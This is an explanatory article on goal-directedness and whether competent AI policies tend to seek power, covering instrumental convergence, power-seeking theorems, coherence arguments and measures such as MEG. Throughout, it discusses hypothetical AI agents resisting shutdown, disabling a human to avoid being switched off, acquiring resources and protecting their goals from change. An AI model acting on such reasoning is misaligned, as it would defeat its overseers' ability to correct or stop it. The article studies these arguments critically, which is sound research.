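# Goal-directedness, and whether competent goal-directed policies tend to seek power

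## The question and the ideas it needs

Goal-directedness is the degree to which an agent's behaviour aims at a goal. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a chess program or a robot. The term "goal-directedness" comes up mostly in AI safety, the study of how advanced artificial intelligence might do serious harm and how to prevent it. It matters there because of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals share many intermediate goals, such as staying active and gaining resources. If the claim is right, a machine with a harmless purpose could still resist shutdown or compete with people for resources, because both would help it achieve that purpose.

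Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved part of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They showed that in many environments the best behaviour for most goals keeps options open and avoids shutdown. In this literature, power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and an agent that keeps its options open retains some of that ability. But the proof covers only agents that behave perfectly, and Turner and colleagues remark that even superhuman programs rarely do. The question is therefore whether there is reason to expect an agent to seek power if it is good, but not perfect, at pursuing some goal.

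### Where the idea came from

The modern argument starts with AI researcher Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The paper was published in conference proceedings in February 2008. In the accompanying talk, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so letting anyone unplug it would be very bad by its own standard, and Omohundro predicted that it would try to stop them. The same reasoning gives it a motive to acquire more computing hardware, improve its own algorithms, and protect its goal from tampering, since it would play less chess if it stopped valuing chess.

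None of this depends on how the robot works inside. Omohundro considered a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he granted that the argument fails for a "perverse" goal such as turning oneself off, but thought such goals irrelevant to most real systems. The conclusion of that later piece is about what a chess player *should* do given its goal, while the talk described what a chess robot *will* do. Most of the subject concerns the difference between these two claims.

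The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it the wording that later writers usually quote. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some things make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology, and resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to file tax returns, even though filing them helps with most of their other plans.

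Bostrom's version has qualifications that people often leave out when they retell it. The argument for self-preservation applies to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. Technology and resources take effort to acquire, and an agent may reasonably judge them not worth that effort. An agent among rivals of similar strength faces strategic complications that Bostrom said nobody fully understood. He also expected the prediction to hold better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would be useful to them. That is why he wrote mainly about superintelligence, a hypothetical agent whose reasoning far exceeds any human's.

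Neither author emphasized the word "power". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default*, observes that later researchers introduced it as a heading for most of the items on these lists. Survival, resources, information and better cognition all help an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are.

### The objection that machines did not evolve

In September 2019, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador rejected this picture in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in the history of violent primates, but intelligence no more produces a wish to dominate than horns do. They cited orangutans as highly intelligent animals that seek little dominance, at least among the females. In their view, animals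 have survival instincts because of natural selection. AI systems never went through it, so they had no need to develop such an instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

This mostly fails as a reply to Omohundro and Bostrom. Bostrom had already granted that an artificial agent might not value its survival for its own sake, but he argued that it would still have a reason to survive as a means to its goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point in the public discussion of the article with a tiny formal model. A robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that puts the human out of action. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, although nobody has built fear or ambition into the robot.

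LeCun and Zador had better arguments in that discussion than in the article. LeCun noted that the robot has no reason to stay on once the coffee arrives, and that designers would have to be remarkably foolish to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. Zador added that a robot that attacks people risks retaliation, so attacking is seldom the best plan except in a model built to make it so. In these replies, they accept the logic of instrumental reasons but dispute which goals and circumstances real machines will have. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) concedes the point about coffee and places the worry in "broadly-scoped" goals, which cover long periods, large scales or unfamiliar situations.

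Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) shows that the doubt persists. It traces the fear of AI to desire rather than intelligence, and asks whether a machine can want things at all. Instrumental convergence does not require a machine to feel desire, but it does require the machine's behaviour to be organised around some outcome. The theory of evolution does not settle whether a given machine's behaviour is organised this way.

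Turner reexamined the 2019 exchange in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* and found it confused. He pointed out that evolution producing survival instincts doesn't show that nothing else can. He did think the article raised a good question about why an AI's objective must reward power-seeking if people choose that objective. He thought the two sides should have specified an environment, stated their beliefs about the agent's likely objective, and then debated how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent learns to do it.

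### A vocabulary for the question

Asking the question that way requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards.

A **Markov decision process**, or MDP, models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In the video game Pac-Man, the state is what the screen shows, the actions are the directions of movement, and the rules determine what the screen may show next. How the player reached a state doesn't affect what can happen from there.

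A **policy** is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. "Run if a ghost is within three squares, otherwise go to the nearest dot" is a policy for Pac-Man. The definition covers only behaviour, so a lookup table, a neural network and a person can all follow the same policy.

A **reward function** gives each state a number, and in the theorems it represents a goal. Pac-Man's ordinary score suggests one reward function. Another would give a high number to screens where the player sits in the bottom left corner, a strange but possible goal. Turner and colleagues define "most goals" by keeping the environment fixed and letting the reward function vary.

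The **discount rate**, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At a rate of one half, a reward one step away counts half as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. An agent with a discount rate near 1 is far-sighted.

Add up the discounted rewards along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the sum is the **return**:

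R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

When chance affects which path occurs, the **expected return** is the average return over the possible paths, each weighted by its probability. A gamble that yields a return of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise has an expected return of 5.

An **optimal policy** is one that no other policy beats in expected return, for a given reward function and discount rate. A chess player with an optimal policy for winning would never fail to win from a winning position. Every reward function on a finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, though for a game like chess nobody can write it down. A **competent policy** achieves its goal well across many situations without being optimal. A grandmaster, for example, beats almost everyone but still misses winning moves. "Well" is vague, and much depends on how it is defined.

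### Candy now, or wait

A very small MDP shows what the theorems are about. The agent begins in a state called *start* and has two actions. It can take candy and keep it for good, or it can wait. From the waiting state, it must choose between chocolate and a hug, and that choice is also permanent.

```
start --> candy      (for good)
start --> wait --> chocolate  (for good)
              \--> hug        (for good)
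```

Three of the five states are final outcomes that the agent can never leave. An agent that waits gives up the candy but still has a choice to make. It therefore has more power, in the sense that matters here, than an agent that has the candy and no choices left.

The same diagram can represent a choice about shutdown, which Turner and colleagues model as a final state that the agent enters and never leaves. If "candy" is shutdown, then "wait" means staying on with two possible futures still open. The diagram illustrates only the tendency to keep options open. It contains no other agents, so it cannot show whether one agent's power comes at another's expense.

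### Three claims that often run together

Discussions of power-seeking tend to slide between these statements:

- Power is useful for most goals.
- The best policy for most goals seeks power.
- The agents that people actually build will seek power.

Bostrom's thesis links the top statement to the bottom one with the word "implying". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two. He calls the first Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and the second Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. The theorems address the statement between these two, which is about best policies.

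Power can be useful without being part of the best policy, because getting it can be a detour. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small counterexample in which one of two routes leads to more power, but the other is better for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions. At some point the best thing to do with an option is to use it up, as when people spend the money they have earned. So the claim that the best policies tend to seek power needs its own proof, with conditions on the environment.

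Extending claims about the best policies to real agents is harder. Omohundro argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles forever. A machine able to modify itself would therefore have reason to remove these inconsistencies, and so would move towards ideal rationality. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. Tarsney, who assumes ideally rational agents in his own formal work, is also sceptical that optimisation pressure must produce them.

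Thorstad's doubt is about the goals themselves. He writes that money would help with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. For someone with all of those values, leaving the bank alone may well be the best policy, so this is not strictly a case of an agent falling short of its best policy. The example does show that counting possible goals cannot settle what agents will do, because the goals of actual agents are not drawn at random. Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe also requires agents to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, which most people who want a salary do not want to do.

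The step from best policies to real agents therefore needs separate accounts of goal-directedness and competence. *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (adamShimi, 2020) lists the difference between having a goal and being good at achieving it among the first points that anyone studying the concept has to untangle. In the diagram, an agent that wants a hug but looks only one step ahead sees no hug there and takes the candy. It has a goal but pursues it badly. Another agent always waits out of habit, whatever lies beyond. It keeps its options open as the theorems describe, but no goal explains why, and its waiting here is no reason to expect it to resist shutdown elsewhere.

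A policy that is competent but not optimal may behave differently from the optimal one. Suppose a far-sighted agent likes chocolate best and candy almost as much. Its optimal policy is to wait for the chocolate. A policy of taking the candy at once gives up very little, so it counts as competent by any relaxed standard.

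## What may count as a goal

One definition of a goal-directed system is a system that maximises some utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and expected utility averages those numbers just as expected return averages returns. But every system fits this definition of goal-directedness, as AI researcher Rohin Shah argued with a fully general construction.

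### A utility function for anything

For any policy, we can define an "outcome" as the complete history of the world's states and the system's actions.

1. Work out what the policy does in every situation it could meet.
2. Collect all the histories that could occur while the system follows the policy.
3. Give each of those histories a utility of 1, and every other history a utility of 0.

A system that follows the policy is certain to produce one of the collected histories, so its expected utility is 1. No policy can do better, so this one is optimal for the function. In the candy diagram, an agent that grabs the candy maximises the function that gives 1 to "start, candy". An agent that waits and takes the hug maximises a function that gives 1 to that history instead. An agent that tosses a coin between the two maximises a function that gives 1 to both histories.

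At each step, Shah's own version awards U(h, a) = 1 point if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. This can fail when a run can end early. Suppose a policy leads to shutdown after three steps, for a total of 3. A system that departed from the policy once, and so avoided shutdown, could collect points for much longer, so the original policy would no longer be optimal. Awarding nothing after the first departure fixes this.

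Shah's best-known example is a robot that just twitches, for instance because its motors are wired to a random number generator. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, distinguishes it from a robot whose goal is to twitch as much as possible. Shah agreed that the second kind of robot would be dangerous, since it would have reason to protect its motors and power supply. The robot in his example has no such reason. If it breaks, it lies still, and the utility function that fits its behavior assigns 1 to the history in which it breaks at that moment.

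Fernandez accepts the construction but points out that the function is useless for prediction, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the robot will do. He compares it to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

### The coherence argument

Shah was criticizing an argument that very capable machines will have goals because inconsistency leads to losses. The argument builds on Omohundro's example of a traveller with circular preferences. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, discusses a version in which the traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up where he started with $150 less.

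Staying at home *dominates* this trip. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), roughly as follows:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it is an expected-utility maximiser.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
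3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be expected-utility maximisers.
4. Expected-utility maximisers are likely to behave as if they have goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, defended the claim about advanced agents. In the statement Ngo quotes, he argues that any optimisation process strong enough to produce such an agent should already have removed inconsistencies simple enough for humans to foresee. He concludes that these agents will look coherent to us, meaning we won't be able to predict any particular violation of coherence.

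Shah objects to the final step. Every policy maximises the expected value of some utility function, so learning that an agent does so rules out no behaviour. The twitching robot is an expected-utility maximiser in this sense, and nobody can exploit it, since it doesn't want anything that a trader could take from it. If being a maximiser were enough to make a machine dangerous, the twitching robot would be dangerous too. The objection leaves room for other reasons to expect goal-directed machines, such as that people may want to build them, but those reasons are about people and engineering and need separate evidence.

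### States and histories

An obvious fix is to assign utility to states of the world rather than to whole histories. The power-seeking theorems also assign reward to states, and their results change if goals are defined over histories. Ngo examined both ways of defining goals.

If utilities apply to histories, no series of choices is incoherent. The traveller who paid $150 to end up in San Francisco can be described as preferring round trips. If utilities apply to states, an agent's choices are coherent only if some fixed assignment of values to states makes each choice the best one available, counting both the next state and everything the agent can expect afterwards. The traveller seems to fail this test, because he could have stayed where he was.

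But Ngo found that this test excludes ordinary goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be missing or forged. Shah suggested to him the similar case of a musician who wants to play a whole song. The musician would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

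The test is also easy to escape. The traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because he is now older and remembers the trip. If those differences matter to him, San Francisco before the trip and San Francisco after it are different outcomes, and his choices are consistent after all. People normally ignore such details. We think someone is inconsistent if they refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, even though they now remember refusing it. But no theorem requires an agent to ignore these details.

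Coherence therefore does little to constrain behaviour until someone decides which features of the world an agent may care about. If people decide this by their own sense of what is important, their predictions rest on that judgement rather than on the standard theorems. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence as a predictor and talk about goal-directedness, which is at least openly a matter of judgement. He later noted that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, but he stood by the broad argument.

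### What the theorems prove

Shah and Ngo mostly question what follows from being an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley denies that any theorem shows advanced agents must be one. He went through the results usually cited and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation.

The most famous is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. A utility function can account for an agent's preferences exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

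- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

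Dutch book arguments concern agents who accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it already assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

The argument from exploitation to the axioms uses money pumps, sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standard. Thornley focuses on the money pump for Completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still prefer neither, they have a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

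Suppose an agent with this gap can have the egg and a dollar, or turn that down and choose between the album and the egg alone. It may turn down the first offer, since it doesn't prefer the egg and dollar to the album. It may then take the egg, since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg, and end up with a dollar less than if it had accepted the first offer.

The agent can avoid this by never taking something worse than an option it has already turned down. After turning down the egg and dollar, it therefore takes the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg alone to the album. Thornley shows that this rule protects an agent against every money pump for Completeness if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason ahead about its own choices. Such an agent is safe from exploitation without being an expected-utility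 maximiser.

In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic replied that Thornley needed a stronger case against Completeness and against other possible exploitation arguments. Thornley has shown that advanced agents can avoid exploitation without having complete preferences. This is enough to block the argument as stated, though it does not show that such agents will have incomplete preferences.

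Thornley's claim is compatible with Shah's because they mean different things by "expected-utility maximiser". Shah could write a utility function for this agent too, since the function only has to match what the agent does. Thornley is asking whether a utility function can capture the agent's attitudes to the egg and the album, and none can. The coherence argument is easy to believe partly because it shifts between the two meanings.

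### Pressure instead of proof

The best defence of the coherence argument, Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), grants that coherence never completely rules out a behaviour. Grace argues that coherence can still make some behaviours much more likely than others, because whether an agent is coherent depends on what it actually prefers, not on whether an observer can invent preferences that would make its behaviour coherent.

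Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off in exchange for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could suppose that the program values exactly this series of purchases. But if it just wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, it is wasting money by its own standard and has a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to fix it, and a competitor without the flaw has an advantage.

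Grace expects an incoherent agent that becomes coherent to stay much the same, but with fewer conflicts among its preferences. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin or to twitch in a particular pattern. Because it no longer works against itself, it will pursue its existing goals more strongly. Grace therefore thinks that pressure towards coherence makes agents more goal-directed on average.

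*Agency and Coherence* offers a related defence based on selection. It describes a population of replicators with random reflexes, some of which turn one thing into another and eventually back into the first. Selection should work against these loops because they use up effort that could go to something else. Similarly, if a training process scores results, a policy that wastes its time in loops will score badly, even if its behaviour maximises some exotic utility function.

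This is a good reason to expect trained systems to circle less, but it depends on what the training process scores, and the theorems don't establish what that is. Grace does not know how strong the pressure is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. It is also unclear whether the argument applies to something with no preferences at all. She tentatively suggests that something inside an agent might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances. Having a preference in this sense is close to having a goal, so her argument may explain how a system with weak, conflicting goals comes to have stronger ones, but it doesn't explain where the first goals come from.

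### Narrowing the field

If every utility function counts as a goal, then everything has a goal, so a useful definition must exclude some utility functions. Three cases help to compare four possible restrictions: a thermostat set to 20 degrees, a program that always chooses an action whose name begins with "A", and a person who keeps her promises. Intuitively, the person has a goal and the program doesn't. The thermostat is a borderline case.

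| What a goal must be | Thermostat | "A" program | Promise-keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple utility function | Passes | Passes | Depends on how hard a promise is to define |
| About the world, not the agent's own outputs | Passes | Fails | Doubtful |
| Framed in the system's own concepts | Fails | Passes only if it understands the rule | Passes |
| Something whose attainable value its actions can change | Passes | Fails | Passes |

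**Simplicity** rules out the function that Shah built for the twitching robot, which has to contain the whole list of twitches, but not the "A" program's function, since "one point for every action beginning with A" is very short. Fernandez sets a stronger requirement, that describing the system as a maximiser must be more efficient than describing its mechanism. Some measures of goal-directedness rest on the same idea. The "A" program fails this requirement, because "choose an action beginning with A" describes its mechanism just as briefly. The promise-keeper is harder to judge, because her goal takes four words in English but a computer program would need a definition of a promise. Fernandez notes that changing the programming language changes such comparisons by at most a fixed amount. For something as small as a thermostat, though, that amount could change which description is shorter.

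Requiring goals to be **about the world** gives the right answer for the "A" program and easily covers the thermostat, whose goal concerns the temperature of a room. It fits the promise-keeper less well, because she cares partly about her own conduct. If she promises to return a book and a stranger returns it first, the book is in the right place but she hasn't kept her promise. Ngo thinks that people who follow moral rules care about how events unfold as well as how they end, and that almost everyone follows such rules to some extent. We could count the promise-keeper's conduct as part of the world, but then we would have to count the "A" program's choices too. The requirement also excludes the robot that wants to twitch as much as possible, although that robot has an obvious reason to protect itself.

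Ngo later proposed framing goals in terms of the system's own concepts, which may refer to outcomes, moral rules or its own thoughts. The promise-keeper fits this proposal best. She understands what a promise is, so she can recognise one made by email or with a nod, and her goal extends to situations she has never met. A thermostat has a sensor but no concept of temperature. The "A" program has a goal only if it understands its rule, and a few lines of code that compare letters do not amount to understanding. The drawback is that researchers would have to say what a concept is and find the concepts inside a system before they could tell what its goals are, and finding them in a large neural network is far from a solved problem.

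The remaining restriction concerns **attainable value**, the highest expected utility that an agent can still achieve from where it is. A utility function counts as a goal only if the agent's actions can change this number. A thermostat that leaves the heating off on a cold night lowers it, because the next half hour will be worse whatever the thermostat does afterwards. The promise-keeper lowers it if she sleeps through an appointment, because she can't undo that. The "A" program's utility function fails this test if the program gets full marks whenever it picks an "A" action from those on offer, since nothing it does now affects its marks later. Shah's step-by-step function also fails when every run has the same length. But his function over whole histories passes, because a single wrong twitch permanently reduces the attainable value from 1 to 0. To exclude it, we would also need something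 like a simplicity requirement.

Attainable value is most closely connected to power-seeking. An agent that can attain the maximum value from any position has no reason to prefer one position to another, and so no reason to keep its options open. An agent whose prospects depend on its position may have such a reason, but how much power it needs still depends on the goal. For example, a person whose only aim is never to break a promise can achieve it without power, by never making one.

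## Goal-directedness defined by what best predicts behaviour

Even if we restrict what counts as a goal, we still need a way to decide whether a particular machine has one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has goals if treating it as though it had them is a good way to predict what it will do. Fernandez's requirement that describing a system as a maximiser must be more efficient than describing its mechanism is a version of the same idea.

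Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting something, which he called stances:

- On the **physical stance**, we find out what the thing consists of and apply the laws of physics.
- On the **design stance**, we assume that an engineer, or evolution, gave its parts a purpose and that they work. Someone who knows what a circuit's logic gates do can predict its output without thinking about electrons.
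- On the **intentional stance**, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given where it is, and what it ought to want given its purpose, and we predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

We can predict some of a chess program's behaviour by assuming that it wants to win, whereas nobody can predict it by tracking every transistor. For example, we can predict that it will take an undefended queen. We can also predict that it will beat us, even if we don't know how.

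Dennett's intentional stance doesn't help with everything. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if it's too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The stance is more useful for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, even though one of its neural networks can play well just by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. Describing that network's mechanism means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

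By this test, the utility function made to fit the twitching robot doesn't count as a goal, since it predicts nothing.

Dennett's test leaves "a good way to predict" vague. It could mean predictions that are more accurate or that take less effort, and both depend on what the observer knows and can compute. People also take the intentional stance very readily. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords and turned users' remarks back into questions, and he was alarmed at how quickly people became attached to it.

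### Five tests and an objection

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what people had written about goal-directedness and drew out five tests for any proposed definition:

1. Goals can't include every utility function. They must be a narrower set, or something else entirely.
2. The more goal-directed a system is, the better its goal should explain and predict its behaviour, compared with an account of its mechanism.
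3. The more goal-directed it is, the better it should adapt when its environment changes.
4. The more goal-directed it is, the longer the timescale of its goals should be.
5. It needs only a minimal ability to achieve its goal, but it should work towards the goal more efficiently the more goal-directed it is.

The test about adapting resembles the contrast psychologists draw between goal-directed behaviour and habit, which is quick and takes little effort but is inflexible. The test about timescales comes almost entirely from AI safety. Dennett has no such requirement, and a frog that wants only the next fly could meet his definition. The last test allows for bad chess players, who may want to win as much as good ones do. Distinguishing wanting from ability is a separate problem.

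The intentional stance handles prediction and adaptation well. Its account of what goals are is weaker because it relies on the everyday idea of a desire. The stance also does not address timescales.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, objected to collecting tests in this way. He preferred to look for a definition on which the standard arguments about AI risk make sense. If none exists, the arguments are wrong, which would be good news. Shah agreed that he would choose whichever definition made the risk argument work best, and doubted that one built on the ordinary meaning of "goal" would be very informative about risk. The reviewers replied that it would be very hard to show that no definition works. They preferred to make the ordinary idea of a goal precise and then check whether the arguments still hold. Kokotajlo answered that trying hard and failing to find a definition that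 supports the arguments would be better evidence against them.

For the question of power-seeking, Kokotajlo and Shah have the better standard, because a definition could match ordinary usage perfectly without helping us predict whether a machine will resist shutdown. The argument for power-seeking assumes that a machine's goals extend some way into the future and that they keep guiding it in situations nobody has observed. The second assumption is needed because a machine's first real opportunity to gain power will probably be new to it. We should therefore judge any formal measure of goal-directedness partly on whether a high score is evidence that a machine's goals have either of these properties.

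### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's test into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. The first treats the system as a *device*, which follows a rule that leads directly from its past observations and actions to its next action. The second treats it as an *agent*, which has a goal and acts, more or less reliably, to best achieve it.

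The calculation starts from a record of what the system observed and did, which they call a trajectory:

1. List the possible devices and give each a weight, according to how plausible it is in advance.
2. Work out how likely each device was to produce the recorded actions, and take the weighted average. Call this D.
3. Do the same for a list of possible goals, allowing for agents that make mistakes. Call this A.
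4. If agents and devices seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | trajectory) = A / (A + D)

They tested this in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right. Their devices respond only to the kind of square ahead and to their own last move. That gives 24 circumstances with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. Their agents know the map and want to reach one of the four balloons. An agent usually makes a best move but sometimes errs, and the calculation averages over all possible error rates.

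The table gives the results as "surprise", the negative natural logarithm of the trajectory's probability under each explanation. Lower is better, and a gap of g means the trajectory was eᵍ times as likely under the explanation with the lower surprise.

| What the triangle did | Surprise (device) | Surprise (agent) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
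| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Made 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The verdicts mostly match common sense, but some of the numbers are odd. The direct route was about 940 times as likely under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. For the slow route the figure was nearly 100,000, although the triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours. The calculation measures how much evidence there is for a goal, and a long, inefficient route can provide more evidence than a short, direct one.

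The result for the triangle that changed direction depends on Orseau and colleagues' added assumption that agents can switch goals, with a probability that falls as the trajectory goes on. Without this assumption, the surprise under the agent explanation rises from 30.3 to 92.1, and the method classifies the same movements as those of a device.

In another trial the triangle followed the walls, and the calculation favoured a device, since "turn right when there is a wall ahead" predicts the path very simply. The result could hardly have been different, because avoiding walls, the goal an observer might attribute to the triangle, was not among the four goals. For the random moves, predicting each move by rolling a fair four-sided die would give a surprise of 138.6. Both explanations did worse than that, so the 92% means only that the device explanation was the less bad of the two.

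Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version that covers every rule and goal a computer could represent. An explanation that needs a program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so longer programs get less weight. The twitching robot's utility function is so long that it would get almost none.

But one of the possible device programs is a general planner with a goal plugged in. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, with a fixed extra penalty for including the planner, so the agent explanation can never beat the device explanation by more than that penalty. To weaken this effect, they suggest a weighting that also penalises devices for slow computation. The agent explanation isn't penalised for the computation its planning requires, so everything may then start to look like an agent unless the weighting also penalises complicated goals more heavily.

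To use the method, an observer needs the trajectory, a model of the environment, and weighted lists of devices and goals. A verdict of "agent" supports predictions about new situations, because an agent whose goal is to reach the magenta balloon has a best move from every square, but the experiments didn't test those predictions. A path to the magenta balloon is equally good evidence that the goal is to reach the part of the grid where the balloon is, and an observer would have to move the balloon to distinguish the two goals. The verdict is also little evidence about long-term goals, because all four goals on the list were of the same kind and the triangle could achieve any of them within a few dozen steps.

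### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a newer measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores how goal-directed a system is towards a particular goal. In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves left or right.

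The cheese's position S affects the mouse's move D, and S and D together determine T, whether the mouse gets the cheese. A diagram of these causes, with a probability for each variable given its direct causes, is a causal Bayesian network.

To propose a goal, the observer treats D as a decision and adds a utility function U that depends on T. Here, U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

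To predict what a mouse with that goal would do, the observer has to allow for mistakes, so they consider every average utility that some policy could achieve. For each one, they find the maximum entropy policy, which achieves that utility while being as random as possible in other respects. Suppose we know only that the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time. It might always succeed on the right and succeed 60% of the time on the left, but we have no reason to think so. The maximum entropy policy succeeds 80% of the time on both sides.

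**Compare the predictions with the behaviour.** The observer picks whichever of these policies best predicts what the mouse really does. The score is how much better it predicts than uniform guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log 1/|D| ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for U. The sum is over all decisions D, Pa_D is whatever directly influences D, and |D| is the number of options at D. E_π is an average over what the system does in practice.

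Now take a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With only one decision to make, every maximum-entropy policy has the form

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The number β stands for how rational the mouse is. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. The best prediction for this mouse has β = ln 2, which gives 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of that prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing left or right with equal probability gives ln ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. The same calculation for other mice gives:

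| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Average utility | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always (optimal) | 1 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 50% (random) | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| Never (anti-optimal) | −1 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They note that anyone who dislikes it can make the score negative when a policy does worse than chance. The sign is essential for questions about power, because without it a machine that always gives its resources away would score the same for the goal of having resources as one that always hoards them.

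Doubling every utility doesn't change the score. This improves on simply inserting a utility function into the older method that MEG adapts, which makes the cheese-loving mouse look more goal-directed when its utilities are larger. The score is zero if the system can't affect the goal. The maximum score is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options, so it grows with the size of the problem. A score of 20 in a big maze may therefore be less impressive than 0.69 in the corridor.

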